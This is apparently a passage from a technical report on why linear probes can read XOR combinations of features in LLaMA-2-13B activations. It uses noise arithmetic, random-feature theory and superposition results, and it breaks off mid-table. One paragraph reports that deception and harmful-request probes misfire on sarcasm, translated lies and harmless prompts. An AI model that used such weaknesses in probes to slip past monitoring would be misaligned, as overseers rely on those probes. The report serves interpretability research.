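Marks himself found the explanation "a bit surprising". For near-perfect accuracy, the probe needs either many features with the right correlations or a few with very little noise. He saw no reason why many features should correlate strongly with the AND of two random properties but only weakly with each property alone.

However, the probe doesn't need features that match this description. Consider a feature that fires on 80% of inputs when both a and b are true, 60% when only a is, 40% when only b is, and 30% when neither is. It depends on a alone seven times as strongly as on the interaction between a and b, so it looks like a slightly noisy copy of a. Its interaction coefficient is still 0.025, the same as that of the feature that leans towards AND, and the probe can subtract the rest of its dependence on a and b.

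The properties a and b also don't have to be related in meaning. Suppose a feature fires on 10% of inputs when neither is true, and a and b each double this rate. The feature then fires on 20% of inputs when only one is true and 40% when both are, so the interaction coefficient is again 0.025. The product appears because the two effects multiply, even though neither property changes how the other works. It would disappear only in the special case where the effects added up exactly in percentage points. Any feature that depends on both a and b is therefore likely to have some interaction, though it may be very small.

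One commenter had said that any nonlinear function of a and b would do. Marks replied that he still saw no obvious reason for a model to compute such a function of two arbitrary features and store it separately. On the aggregation view, the model only has to compute features whose firing rates depend on both words. Even features with a clear purpose respond to unexpected things. The Google DeepMind team found a neuron that distinguishes baseball players from other athletes and helps the model name their sport. On ordinary text, it also fired on the word "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

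This reply makes the aggregation view more plausible but less specific. If stray responses count, the features that supply the XOR might have no meaningful connection to Alice, Bob or negation, and the interaction could come from ordinary nonlinear mixing of everything in the sentence. The view differs from that explanation only if most of the signal comes from features the model learned for a purpose.

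### What the view predicts

If the model never computes the XOR, the activations should vary much less along the XOR's direction than along the directions of a and b. Marks's plots are consistent with this. When he ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, *has_not* appeared along the first and *has_alice* along the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. One reader thought the difference in variation looked too small to explain much, although the XOR may also be spread over weaker directions that the plots didn't show.

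A weak signal would also explain why readable XORs don't ruin other probes, a puzzle that Marks raised. Suppose activations contain a with strength s and the product ab with strength r, along perpendicular directions, and someone trains a probe for a using only inputs where b is false. On those inputs ab equals −a, so the product is as informative as a, and the probe weights the two directions in proportion to s and −r. When b becomes true, the product changes sign, and the probe's signal falls from s² + r² to s² − r². If the two strengths are equal, the signal vanishes and accuracy falls to chance. But if r is a third of s, the signal falls by only a fifth.

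The transfer results fit this pattern. Marks trained a probe for *label* on statements that began with "Alice:", and it worked well on statements that began with "Bob:". A probe trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it. In the first case, the relevant XOR is *has_alice XOR label*, which has no obvious use. In the second, it is *has_not XOR label*, which a model that knows geography probably represents strongly. Other explanations can also account for these results if they imply that useless XORs are weakly represented.

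Probe training itself may widen the difference. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) finds that linear probes tend to rely on high-variance features, and that rescaling every direction to the same variance can make them less sensitive to spurious correlations. A probe for an ordinary feature would therefore mostly ignore a weak XOR, but an XOR probe has to use it because the strong directions for a and b don't predict the XOR on their own.

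The view also predicts that an XOR probe will fail when the correlations change. A feature like "Bob is about to object" might vary with the product in short lines of dialogue but not in a legal contract, even if both contain "Alice" and "not". The weights that the probe learned on dialogue would then add up features that no longer correlate with the product. If the model computed the XOR for later layers to use, the probe should transfer better, because those layers have fixed weights and can use the XOR only if it is represented the same way in different texts.

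Probes for other properties often fail in this way. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In *Position* (2026), which tests the evidence for deception in language models, existing deception probes often fired when a model was openly sarcastic or translating someone else's lie. Both results suggest the probes had learned the typical wording or setting of their training examples.

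*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for the truth of medical statements worked across writing styles and specialties. On new collections of questions, their scores fell by 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found the same kind of failure in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, but new probes trained on the new data still worked well. The activations still contained the information, but their relationship to it had changed. A probe that assembles an XOR from correlated features should also fail on new texts and work again after retraining, if those texts contain other features that vary with the product.

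A probe's failure to transfer would not prove that it relies on correlated features, though. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined probes built from a few sparse-autoencoder features that did badly on new data. Removing the features that another language model labeled spurious helped on two datasets, but the paper concluded that spurious correlations weren't the main cause. Some features that represented the right property stopped responding to it in the new texts.

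Marks reported transfer tests for his *label* probes but not for his XOR probes. The product-review experiment doesn't test transfer, because the commenter trained new probes on the reviews. A direct test would be to train a probe for *has_alice XOR has_not* on the city statements and apply it unchanged to other texts in which all four combinations of the two features are equally common.

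## How many correlated features are needed, and what noise does

The number of correlated features a probe must add up to read an XOR depends on how large each feature's interaction is compared with its noise, and on how much of that noise the features share. Noise here means variation in a feature's value between sentences with the same values of a and b. A language model's activations for a given text are the same every time, so this variation comes from the rest of the sentence, such as which city it mentions.

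### Features with independent noise

Suppose that n features each have an interaction coefficient g and noise with standard deviation s, and that the probe has already cancelled the parts that depend on a or b alone. With ab coded as +1 or −1, the value of feature i is then

xᵢ = g·ab + eᵢ

where the noise eᵢ averages zero and is independent of the other features' noise. Since the sign of a coefficient doesn't matter to the probe, g stands for its size. The probe adds up the features and compares the total with zero:

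- Every feature pushes the total the same way, so the signal is n·g when ab is +1 and −n·g when it is −1.
- Independent noise partly cancels. Its variances add up to n·s², so the standard deviation of the total is only √n·s.
- The probe makes a mistake when the noise is larger than n·g and has the opposite sign to the signal.

Dividing the signal by the noise gives D = √n·g/s, and therefore

accuracy = Φ(D) = Φ(√n·g/s)

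Φ is the normal cumulative distribution: Φ(D) is the probability that a normally distributed number lies less than D standard deviations above its mean. The total is close to normal when n is large, even if each feature is only on or off. For a given accuracy, let z be the number for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy, which is 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. The probe then needs

n = (z·s/g)²

| g/s | Features for 95% | Features for 99% |
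|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 271 | 541 |
| 0.06 | about 750 | about 1,500 |
| 0.05 | 1,082 | 2,165 |
| 0.02 | 6,764 | 13,530 |

These counts, and the other calculations below without a named source, were made for this report. They are not measurements of a language model.

The 0.06 row describes the earlier feature that fires on 30% of inputs when a and b are both true and 20% otherwise. Its interaction coefficient is 0.025. An on-off feature that fires with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 in the cell where a and b are both true and 0.16 in the other three. The average variance is 0.1725, so s, its square root, is about 0.415.

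Because the formula squares g/s, halving this ratio quadruples the number of features needed. Halving the noise therefore helps as much as doubling the strength of the interaction. Suppose a feature had the same coefficient of 0.025 but took graded values with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 87 copies with independent noise would give 99% accuracy, whereas it takes 1,500 on-off features to do the same.

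A weak interaction may not lift a probe above the 75% baseline. Φ(D) exceeds 75% only when D is above about 0.67, and below that a probe does better without using the interaction.

### How many features fit into 5,120 dimensions

An activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 coordinates, so it can hold at most 5,120 features with linearly independent directions. If all of them varied with the product equally strongly and had independent noise, 99% accuracy would require a g/s of at least 2.326/√5,120, or about 0.033. For an on-off feature that fires on about a fifth of inputs, this means its firing rate would have to differ by 2.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" cells. With a g/s of 0.02, all 5,120 features would give 92% accuracy.

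Superposition lets a model store more features than it has dimensions by overlapping their directions, but this doesn't usually help the XOR probe. The probe has only 5,120 weights, so it can't weight, say, 20,000 features independently, and many of them enter its sum with the wrong size or sign. If the signs of the interactions are unrelated to the features' directions, the 20,000 features help on average exactly as much as 5,120 independent ones would. They help more if features with interactions of the same sign tend to share directions, because the activation then already contains their sum.

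*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how many overlapping features linear probes can read individually. The paper assumes that the activation is a sum of the active features' directions, and that at most k of the m features are active at once. A probe for one feature picks up interference from each other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between the probe's weights and that feature's direction. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, the total interference is less than ε.

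Random directions overlap less as the number of dimensions grows, and about k²·log m dimensions are enough for any fixed ε. The number of features that fit therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number that can be active at once grows only as the square root of the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues also prove that linear probes need at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, which is almost as many. This lower bound holds even if the features are true or false and the probes only have to compare a weighted sum with a threshold. A nonlinear decoder could work with about k·log(m/k) dimensions.

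With the constants in the upper-bound proof and an error below one half, 5,120 dimensions are enough for a million features if no more than four are active at once. Four seems very few for a language model, but the guarantee covers every feature and every combination of active features. An XOR probe needs a much weaker guarantee, because it reads a single quantity and can tolerate errors in individual features if those errors mostly average out. Interference then just adds to s.

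Garg and colleagues show that the weights that read a feature only have to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. They don't have to point along the direction that stores the feature, and in one of their constructions, every feature's probe is almost perpendicular to the feature's own direction. The direction of an XOR probe is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores anything.

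However, separating overlapping features makes a probe more sensitive to noise. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that theory guarantees perfect recovery only without noise. If the directions of two features have a cosine similarity of 0.9, a probe that reads one and ignores the other keeps only 44% of the signal, while the noise stays the same. A probe that aggregates such features would need about five times as many of them to compensate. Lu and colleagues also found that language models were less reliable at answering questions that combine two facts when the representations of the facts pointed in similar directions. This suggests that overlap hurts performance in practice, although the correlation doesn't prove that it caused the failures.

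### When features share their noise

Independence is a generous assumption, since the subject, length and style of a sentence can each affect many features at once. Suppose that the noise in any two features has correlation c. The variance of the total is then the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

n·s² + n(n − 1)·c·s² = n·s²·[1 + (n − 1)c]

The signal is still n·g. The n features are therefore worth only n/[1 + (n − 1)c] independent ones, which can never exceed 1/c. With c = 0.01 and g/s = 0.1, the accuracies are:

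| Features | Equivalent independent features | Accuracy if noise were independent | Accuracy with c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 84% | 76% |
| 500 | 83 | 98.7% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 98 | over 99.9% | 84% |

Accuracy levels off at Φ(1), or 84%, however many features the probe adds. Reaching 99% with the same g/s would require the correlation to be below about 0.0018.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they ask how much the brain can learn about a stimulus by pooling many noisy neurons. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) derives this formula for neurons that all respond alike. With a correlation of 0.1, which the paper describes as typical of the cortex and retina, 100 neurons are as informative as about 9 independent ones, and 1,000 are as informative as about 10.

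#### How a probe can cancel shared noise

The ceiling exists because all the features have the same interaction and the same shared noise, so any weights that cancel the noise also cancel the signal. A probe can get past the ceiling if the activation also contains a feature that carries the shared noise but doesn't vary with ab. If the shared noise came from sentence length, for example, the probe could subtract a multiple of a feature that tracks length. The coordinate x₂, useless by itself, helped detect "not" in the same way in the first worked example.

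If the extra feature tracks the shared noise perfectly, only independent noise remains and the first table applies again. Even if only 90% of the feature's variance comes from the shared noise and the rest is unrelated, the ceiling in the example rises from 84% to 99.9%.

Interactions of opposite sign also help. The earlier feature that leans towards AND has an average of 0.225 + 0.025a + 0.025b + 0.025ab, and the one that leans towards OR has 0.275 + 0.025a + 0.025b − 0.025ab. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

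−0.05 + 0.05ab

so the a and b terms cancel, along with any noise that affects both features equally. Adding the AND feature to the NOR feature also removes a and b, as shown earlier, but it doubles the shared noise because both have positive interactions.

With equally many positive and negative interactions, about 540 features again give 99% accuracy when g/s is 0.1 and c is 0.01. An uneven mix also exceeds the ceiling, and about 1,325 features are enough for 99% accuracy if only one in ten has the opposite sign.

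*Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) works out when correlated noise helps a pair of neurons. The result also applies to two features with interaction coefficients g₁ and g₂ and equal noise. A positive noise correlation helps if it exceeds

2g₁g₂/(g₁² + g₂²)

The last two columns below give D² for the pair as a multiple of its value with independent noise:

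| Interactions of the pair | Correlation helps above | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | never | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| one twice the other | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.47 |
| one is zero | 0 | 1.33 | 5.26 |
| equal and opposite | 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

For any number of features, let w be the interaction vector from the expansion of the average activations. Its entries are half the differences between the average activations with ab = +1 and ab = −1. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the best possible linear probe has

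D² = wᵀΣ⁻¹w

and its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹w. The inverse gives more weight to directions in which the noise is small. The formula assumes that the noise has the same covariance at all four corners of the square and that removing the separate effects of a and b costs nothing. If w points partly along the directions of a and b, removing those effects also removes some of the signal.

Neuroscientists call the corresponding quantity linear Fisher information. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, calculate how adding a neuron to a population changes it. A neuron that doesn't respond to the stimulus can still add information if its noise is correlated with the other neurons' noise in the right way. They also prove that adding a neuron never reduces the information available to the best linear decoder.

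Shared noise therefore limits a probe much less when features differ from one another. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* simulated neurons in the visual cortex and found that increasing a uniform noise correlation slightly improved decoding. The features that vary with *has_alice* and *has_not* presumably also differ in the size and sign of their interactions, so the 84% ceiling is probably too low for them.

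### Noise that no weights can remove

Some shared noise limits a probe's accuracy even when the features are varied. Moosavi and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Moreno-Bote and colleagues of noise that moves the whole population in exactly the same direction as the signal. In an XOR probe, this would be noise along w. It would make a sentence's interaction look stronger, weaker or even reversed, and weights that cancelled the noise would cancel the interaction too.

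Let Σ₀ be the covariance of the other noise and D₀² = wᵀΣ₀⁻¹w. If the extra noise has covariance ε·wwᵀ, then

D² = D₀²/(1 + ε·D₀²)

However large D₀ becomes, D² stays below 1/ε. So 99% accuracy is possible only if ε is below 0.185, which means the extra noise must have a standard deviation below 43% of the signal. Noise of this size can be a small part of the total noise in each feature, and therefore hard to detect by comparing features two at a time.

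Noise of this kind can arise when many units get their information from a few. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that cortical neurons receive input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal. Adding cortical neurons can't average out an error they all inherited. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* likewise argues that, in nonlinear codes, an expanded population can't contain more information than it receives.

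The same limit would apply to a language model. Suppose a thousand features at the final full stop vary with ab only because they all depend on one earlier feature, whose g/s is 0.5. A probe that combines them can't be more than Φ(0.5), or 69%, accurate. A thousand features are useful only if they get the interaction through different routes or if their common source has little noise.

The words needn't cause this problem in Marks's experiment, because "Alice" and "not" leave no doubt about a and b. Any limit would have to come from how the model carries that information to the full stop, and the near-perfect accuracy shows that any such limit is high. XORs that involve *label* are different, because if the model is wrong about where a city is, every feature that depends on that location will also be affected by the error.

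Researchers still disagree about whether this kind of noise limits information in real brains. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, reported signs that it does. Moosavi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from recordings of five mice, with between 17,631 and 21,469 neurons in each. In one mouse, they estimated that information grows roughly as the 0.517th power of the number of neurons. Doubling the information would then take almost four times as many neurons, but there would be no ceiling. This extrapolation assumes that trends in the data continue beyond the number of neurons recorded.

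Moosavi and colleagues' criticism of earlier methods also applies to probes. A curve with a ceiling can fit the data from a limited number of neurons even if the information would keep growing with more neurons. In simulations without a ceiling, they produced an apparent one by reducing the data to fewer dimensions before decoding. Likewise, if an XOR probe's accuracy levels off as researchers give it more high-variance directions, the omitted directions may still carry part of the interaction or help to cancel noise.

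### What it costs to learn the weights

The calculations so far use the best weights, but in practice a probe must estimate them from examples. A simple probe for n features with independent noise sets each feature's weight by multiplying the feature's value by the correct answer, coded as +1 or −1, and averaging over N training examples. When s = 1, each weight equals g plus an estimation error with variance 1/N.

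On a new example, the average signal is the sum of g·g over the features, which is n·g², or D². The variance of the noise is the sum of the squared weights, which is about n·g² from the true part and n/N from the errors. Accuracy is therefore roughly

Φ(D²/√(D² + n/N))

Suppose that n is 5,120 and D is 2.33, enough for 99% with perfect weights:

| Training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|
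| 500 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 2,400 | 97.6% |
| 10,000 | 98.7% |

Here n counts every coordinate that receives a weight, useful or not. If a probe has to choose weights for 5,120 coordinates, n is 5,120 even if ten of them carry the whole interaction.

With about 2,400 training statements, as in Marks's main experiment, 99% accuracy on new statements requires a D of about 2.65. If that D is spread evenly over 5,120 independent features, each feature needs a g/s of 0.037, slightly above the earlier minimum of 0.033.

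The formula covers only the simple probe. Cancelling shared noise also requires an estimate of Σ, and when there are fewer examples than coordinates, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. The probe then needs an additional rule, such as a penalty on large weights, to choose among many solutions. Marks's probes use logistic regression, which is a different procedure, so these accuracies are a rough guide to them.

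#### Why perfect training accuracy proves nothing

A probe can fit its training examples perfectly without finding any interaction. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the labellings of N points that a linear classifier can reproduce without error. His result holds for points in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three points in a plane lying on one line. With d coordinates and a threshold, the classifier can reproduce every labelling if N is at most d + 1.

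In a plane, a line can separate any two-class labelling of three points that don't all lie on one line. With the four corners of a square, a line can reproduce only 14 of the 16 possible labellings, all except XOR and its opposite.

A linear probe with 5,120 coordinates can fit every possible labelling of up to 5,121 points. It could therefore score 100% on 2,400 randomly labelled training statements, but it would score about 50% on new statements labelled the same way. By Cover's formula, it could fit random labels for 10,000 points about 99% of the time, but almost never for 11,000. Perfect training accuracy is informative only when there are more than about twice as many examples as coordinates.

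### Many weak features or a few strong ones

The next table compares Marks's two options for reaching 99% accuracy, which are using many correlated features or a few with very little noise. It assumes independent noise and perfect weights. The last two columns convert g/s into firing rates for features that are active on half of all inputs.

| Features | Required g/s | Fires with one answer | Fires with the other |
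|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 61% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.074 | 54% | 46% |
| 5,120 | 0.033 | 51.6% | 48.4% |

The ten features in the first row would be surprising, because each would be a fairly good XOR detector by itself. It would then be hard to argue that the model represents the XOR only by accident. The thousand features in the third row are individually much more plausible, because each needs a correlation of only about 0.07 with the product.

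It is difficult to get so many weak signals without also getting noise that the probe can't cancel. Marks's sentences are uniform, which may have made this easier, since uniformity reduces s and so raises g/s for features with small interaction coefficients.

Such weak features would be hard to find individually with only 2,400 examples. In a dataset of that size, the correlation between an unrelated feature and the product varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.02. A true correlation of 0.033 would hardly stand out, and about 250 of 5,120 unrelated features would appear significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a correlation of 0.033 reliably, at five standard deviations, would take about 23,000 examples.

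In Marks's plots of a few high-variance directions, the XOR was visible, though somewhat blurred. This is evidence against the most extreme version, in which the interaction is spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions. In that case, four directions together would classify the XOR with only about 53% accuracy, which is too low for it to be visible in a plot. Some directions must therefore have a much higher g/s than 0.037. Each of them may still combine many weak features whose directions overlap, so the plots don't show that the XOR comes from a few strong features.

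Most plausibly, tens or hundreds of directions carry a moderate interaction and the rest contribute little. In that case, near-perfect accuracy doesn't require an implausible number of features. We can't tell from the arithmetic where the interaction comes from, because features the model learned for a purpose could have the same g/s as by-products of its nonlinear steps.

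## The view that ordinary nonlinear mixing supplies the interaction

The interaction need not come from meaningful features. If a neuron receives both a and b and applies a nonlinear function to their sum, its output will often contain an ab term, whatever the neuron is for. A probe could combine these terms from many neurons to read the XOR, without needing a feature like "Bob is about to object". The XOR would still be an incidental representation, as on the aggregation view, but it would come from the network's ordinary nonlinear operations.

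Supporters of this account have suggested three sources of such terms. Features may interfere with each other when a model computes many of them at once. Random nonlinear steps may mix all of a layer's inputs. Or the model may have learned a circuit for another Boolean task, such as computing many ANDs, and a probe can also read XORs from that circuit.

### How a nonlinear step produces an ab term

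Take a ReLU neuron that computes

ReLU(0.5a + 0.3b + t)

with a and b coded as +1 and −1. The number t stands for everything else that the neuron receives. The output at the four corners depends on t:

| t | Both | Only a | Only b | Neither | Interaction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.075 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

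When t is 1, all four sums are positive and ReLU leaves them unchanged, so the neuron is linear in a and b. When t is −1, all four sums are negative and the neuron outputs 0. In between, ReLU changes some sums but not others, which produces an interaction. The row for −0.5 shows a weak version of the AND neuron from the Michael Jordan example.

The sign of the interaction depends only on the two weights. It is positive if the neuron weights a and b with the same sign, and negative if the signs differ. Its size depends on how large the weights are compared with the variation in t. If t varies normally with a standard deviation of 1, and a and b have small weights p and q, the average interaction coefficient is about 0.4pq. Halving both weights therefore divides the interaction by four, and the number of neurons that a probe needs rises about sixteenfold:

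| Weight on a and on b | Average interaction coefficient | Neurons for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.092 | about 240 |
| 0.25 | 0.024 | about 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | about 117,000 |

These counts assume that neurons are alike and have independent noise. Ordinary mixing can easily supply an XOR if both features are strong inputs to many neurons, but it can barely supply one if both are weak inputs.

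### Interference between features

Hoagy, a commenter on Marks's post, proposed that the model computes feature a slightly differently depending on whether b is present, and never computes the XOR separately. In the expansion of the average activations, switching a from false to true moves the activation by 2(u + w) when b is true and by 2(u − w) when b is false, so any systematic difference between the two shifts is an interaction.

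Hoagy's main example is attention. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each token a weight, and a step called softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose a head at the final full stop gives one unit of attention to the name and eight units to the other words. The name's share is 1/9. If the sentence also contains "not", and "not" attracts one unit, the name's share falls to 1/10, and the head copies the same information about the name 10% more weakly.

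With a as +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob, and b as +1 when "not" is present, the head's output along its name direction is

0.106a − 0.006ab

The interaction is only a nineteenth as strong as the signal for the name. The probe can't isolate it using this head alone, because both terms lie along the same direction. It needs another head that also carries the name but loses less attention to "not". Subtracting a multiple of one head's output from the other's cancels a and leaves some of the ab term. In uniform sentences like Marks's, attention to the other words varies little, so the probe could still detect such a small difference over the noise.

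Hoagy expected something similar in ordinary neurons. If a neuron helps write both features, the presence of b may push it into a range where it responds differently to a. More generally, Hoagy suggested that a model can fit more computation into its layers by computing features in a "good enough" way that lets them depend a little on one another.

This version doesn't require a surprising coincidence, since softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores in every head. It also predicts that the XOR will have low signal strength, which fits Marks's plots. But this doesn't favour it over the other explanations, because an XOR the model had learned to compute could also be weak, as Hoagy acknowledged. Hoagy also expected some interference in small models, but the evidence there is mostly negative, as the Pythia-70m results show. Nobody appears to have measured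 how much of the interaction in LLaMA-2-13B comes from attention.

### The network with shuffled weights

Marks considered the more radical possibility that learning plays no part. A deep network repeatedly applies nonlinear functions to weighted sums of its inputs, and with thousands of dimensions, some direction might separate the XOR by chance. If so, a network with random weights should also have such a direction.

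To test this, Marks shuffled the entries of every weight array in LLaMA-2-13B along the array's last dimension. A row containing 0.2, −1.1 and 0.5 might become 0.5, 0.2 and −1.1. Shuffling destroys what the model learned but preserves basic statistics, such as the typical size of the weights, which new random weights might not.

Probes on the shuffled network could still read *has_alice* and *has_not*. This is unsurprising, because the network still represents the token "Alice" by one fixed list of numbers and "Bob" by another, and random layers can carry that difference forward. But the probe for *has_alice XOR has_not* did not beat the 75% baseline, and a probe for *label* also failed. Marks concluded that chance mixing was not the explanation.

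The XOR result is strong evidence that a random network of this size doesn't reproduce the near-perfect accuracy of the trained one, but the shuffled network may still have had some interaction. The probe had to learn 5,120 weights from about 2,400 statements. By the rough formula for the accuracy lost when weights are learned from limited data, an interaction that would give 87% accuracy with ideal weights would give only about 75% here. The dependence between Marks's training and test sets may have lowered the score further.

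### Random layers and copied inputs

Fabien Roger, another reader of the post, distrusted experiments with scores far below 50% and ran a quick simulation. His inputs were lists of +1s and −1s, and each position in the list was a feature. He passed them through ten blocks of random ReLU neurons with skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. This setup imitates a language model's residual stream without any training or text.

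XORs were readable when Roger made the inputs highly redundant by joining many copies of a shorter list, but not when every position in the full list was a separate feature. He noted that language models often hold the same information in many places, but perhaps not to the extent this explanation requires.

Why should copying help, when it adds no information? The following argument is an inference, and not something that Roger reported. Suppose that a random neuron adds up d separate inputs, with its weights scaled so that the total has a standard deviation of about 1. Each input then moves the total by about 1/√d. The interaction between two inputs depends on the product of their effects, so it is proportional to

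(1/√d) × (1/√d) = 1/d

The noise from the other inputs doesn't shrink, so g/s is also proportional to 1/d. The number of features a probe needs is proportional to (s/g)², and therefore to d².

Now suppose that the d positions contain only k separate inputs, each copied r times. The random weights on the copies of an input add up to a single random weight, so the neuron behaves as if it had k inputs. The probe then needs about k² coordinates, while the activation still has k·r of them. In a simulation with 1,000 coordinates, ignoring constant factors, this gives:

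| Separate inputs | Copies of each | Coordinates available | Order of coordinates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 625 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

Without copies of the inputs, the activation is too small by a factor of about d. It becomes large enough once each input has roughly as many copies as there are separate inputs. This explains why Roger needed very redundant inputs, and why moderate repetition might not be enough.

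#### What random-feature theory predicts

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) prove a closely related result in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*. They study networks whose first layer has fixed random weights and where training adjusts only the final weighted sum, as when a linear probe is trained on a random layer. One of their theorems covers inputs that are random lists of d values of +1 or −1, as in Roger's simulation.

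When the number of random neurons is much larger than d but much smaller than d², and there are many more training examples than neurons, the fitted sum recovers the linear part of the target and almost nothing else. If the target is a product of two inputs, the error is about as large as that of always predicting the target's average. The network needs more than about d² neurons to learn such products.

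It also needs more than about d² training examples. The numbers of neurons and examples play nearly symmetrical roles in the theorem, and the smaller number determines what the fitted sum can learn. Mei and colleagues illustrate this symmetry in a simulation with d = 50 and a target of degree four. The error stayed clearly above zero even with around 50³ (125,000) neurons and examples, since the theorem requires far more than 50⁴ of each.

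The theorem holds in the limit of very large d, concerns squared error rather than accuracy, and requires the numbers of neurons and examples to be far apart, so it gives only an order of magnitude for Marks's probes. Those probes had 5,120 coordinates and about 2,400 training examples, which made the number of examples the tighter limit. The square root of 2,400 is about 49, so random mixing could plausibly have supplied the XOR if the sentences varied in a few dozen equally strong ways, but not if they varied in hundreds.

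In practice, however, inputs are not equally strong, and the interaction in a neuron depends on how much of the neuron's variation comes from a and b. In the trained model, *has_not* varied along the strongest direction and *has_alice* along the third strongest, so the two words probably influenced many neurons more than an average input among hundreds would have. Marks did not report the corresponding ranks for the shuffled network. If shuffling made both words much weaker, the interaction would have shrunk with the product of their strengths, while each word could have remained readable.

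The same reasoning suggests why models might make XORs of pairs readable but not XORs of larger groups. Shah had predicted that incidental XORs would weaken as they combined more features. In Mei and colleagues' theorem, a product of three inputs requires more than about d³ neurons and examples, where d is the number of separate inputs. With 50 inputs, the requirement rises from on the order of 2,500 for a pair to 125,000 for a group of three.

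### A circuit learned for another task

A trained network could produce interactions more efficiently than a random one if its task included computing combinations of features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how to compute the AND of every pair of m features, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 features. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, like the AND neuron for Michael Jordan.

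A layer can manage with fewer neurons than pairs if only a few features are active at once. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron receives a small random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. For example, one neuron might compute

ReLU(x₃ + x₁₇ + x₅₈ − 1)

This neuron takes part in computing three ANDs. A linear readout recovers the AND of features 3 and 17 by averaging all the neurons that receive both. A neuron's output is wrong if some of its other features are active, but this seldom happens because few features are active at once. These other features also differ from neuron to neuron, so the errors mostly average out.

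Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error and a fixed limit on active features, the number of neurons only has to grow as a power of log m, where m is the number of features. If the layer receives its features in superposition, their theorem requires about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, though the paper's abstract gives m^(2/3). These results describe how the number of neurons grows with m, and the logarithmic factors can be large. One of the proofs uses a factor of (log m)⁸, which is already about 200,000 for 100 features, so the proven saving appears only when m is very large.

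They also prove that the layer doesn't have to be designed, since a wide layer with random, normally distributed weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable on such sparse inputs. The readout adds up the neurons that weight the two features with the same sign and subtracts those that weight them with opposite signs. As the single ReLU neuron example showed, these are the signs of the neurons' interactions, so the readout collects all the ab terms and cancels much of the rest.

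Sparsity explains the apparent conflict with the requirement for d² random neurons. If only three of 100 features are active, the other 97 contribute nothing to the neuron's sum, so an active pair makes up much of the neuron's input. The number of features active together matters much more than the total number.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that their result on random layers could explain Marks's XORs. If so, the model would contain the XORs but not use them. That explanation alone doesn't fit the shuffled-weights result, because the shuffled network also had random layers. It could still be right if the trained model has something the shuffled one lacks, such as strong and sparse features for the random mixing to act on.

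#### A small network that learned all the ANDs

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network on this task to see what training produces in practice. The network had 100 inputs, exactly three of them active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. A linear readout had to produce all the ANDs. Because most pairs have no active member, Newgas weighted the training examples so that pairs with zero, one and two active members counted equally.

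The trained network didn't use Hänni and colleagues' sparse subsets. Every neuron received every input, and each neuron's weights took only two values, in no apparent pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, this divides the neurons into four classes:

| Class | Weight on v₁ | Weight on v₂ | Expected share of neurons |
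|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% |

Each neuron also adds a constant, which Newgas sets to 0.05 for the illustration. If no other input is active, a B1 neuron therefore computes ReLU(0.1v₁ − 0.25v₂ + 0.05). The classes give these outputs, from which three different weighted sums recover AND, XOR and v₁:

| v₁ | v₂ | A | B1 | B2 | C | AND | XOR | v₁ readout |
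|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
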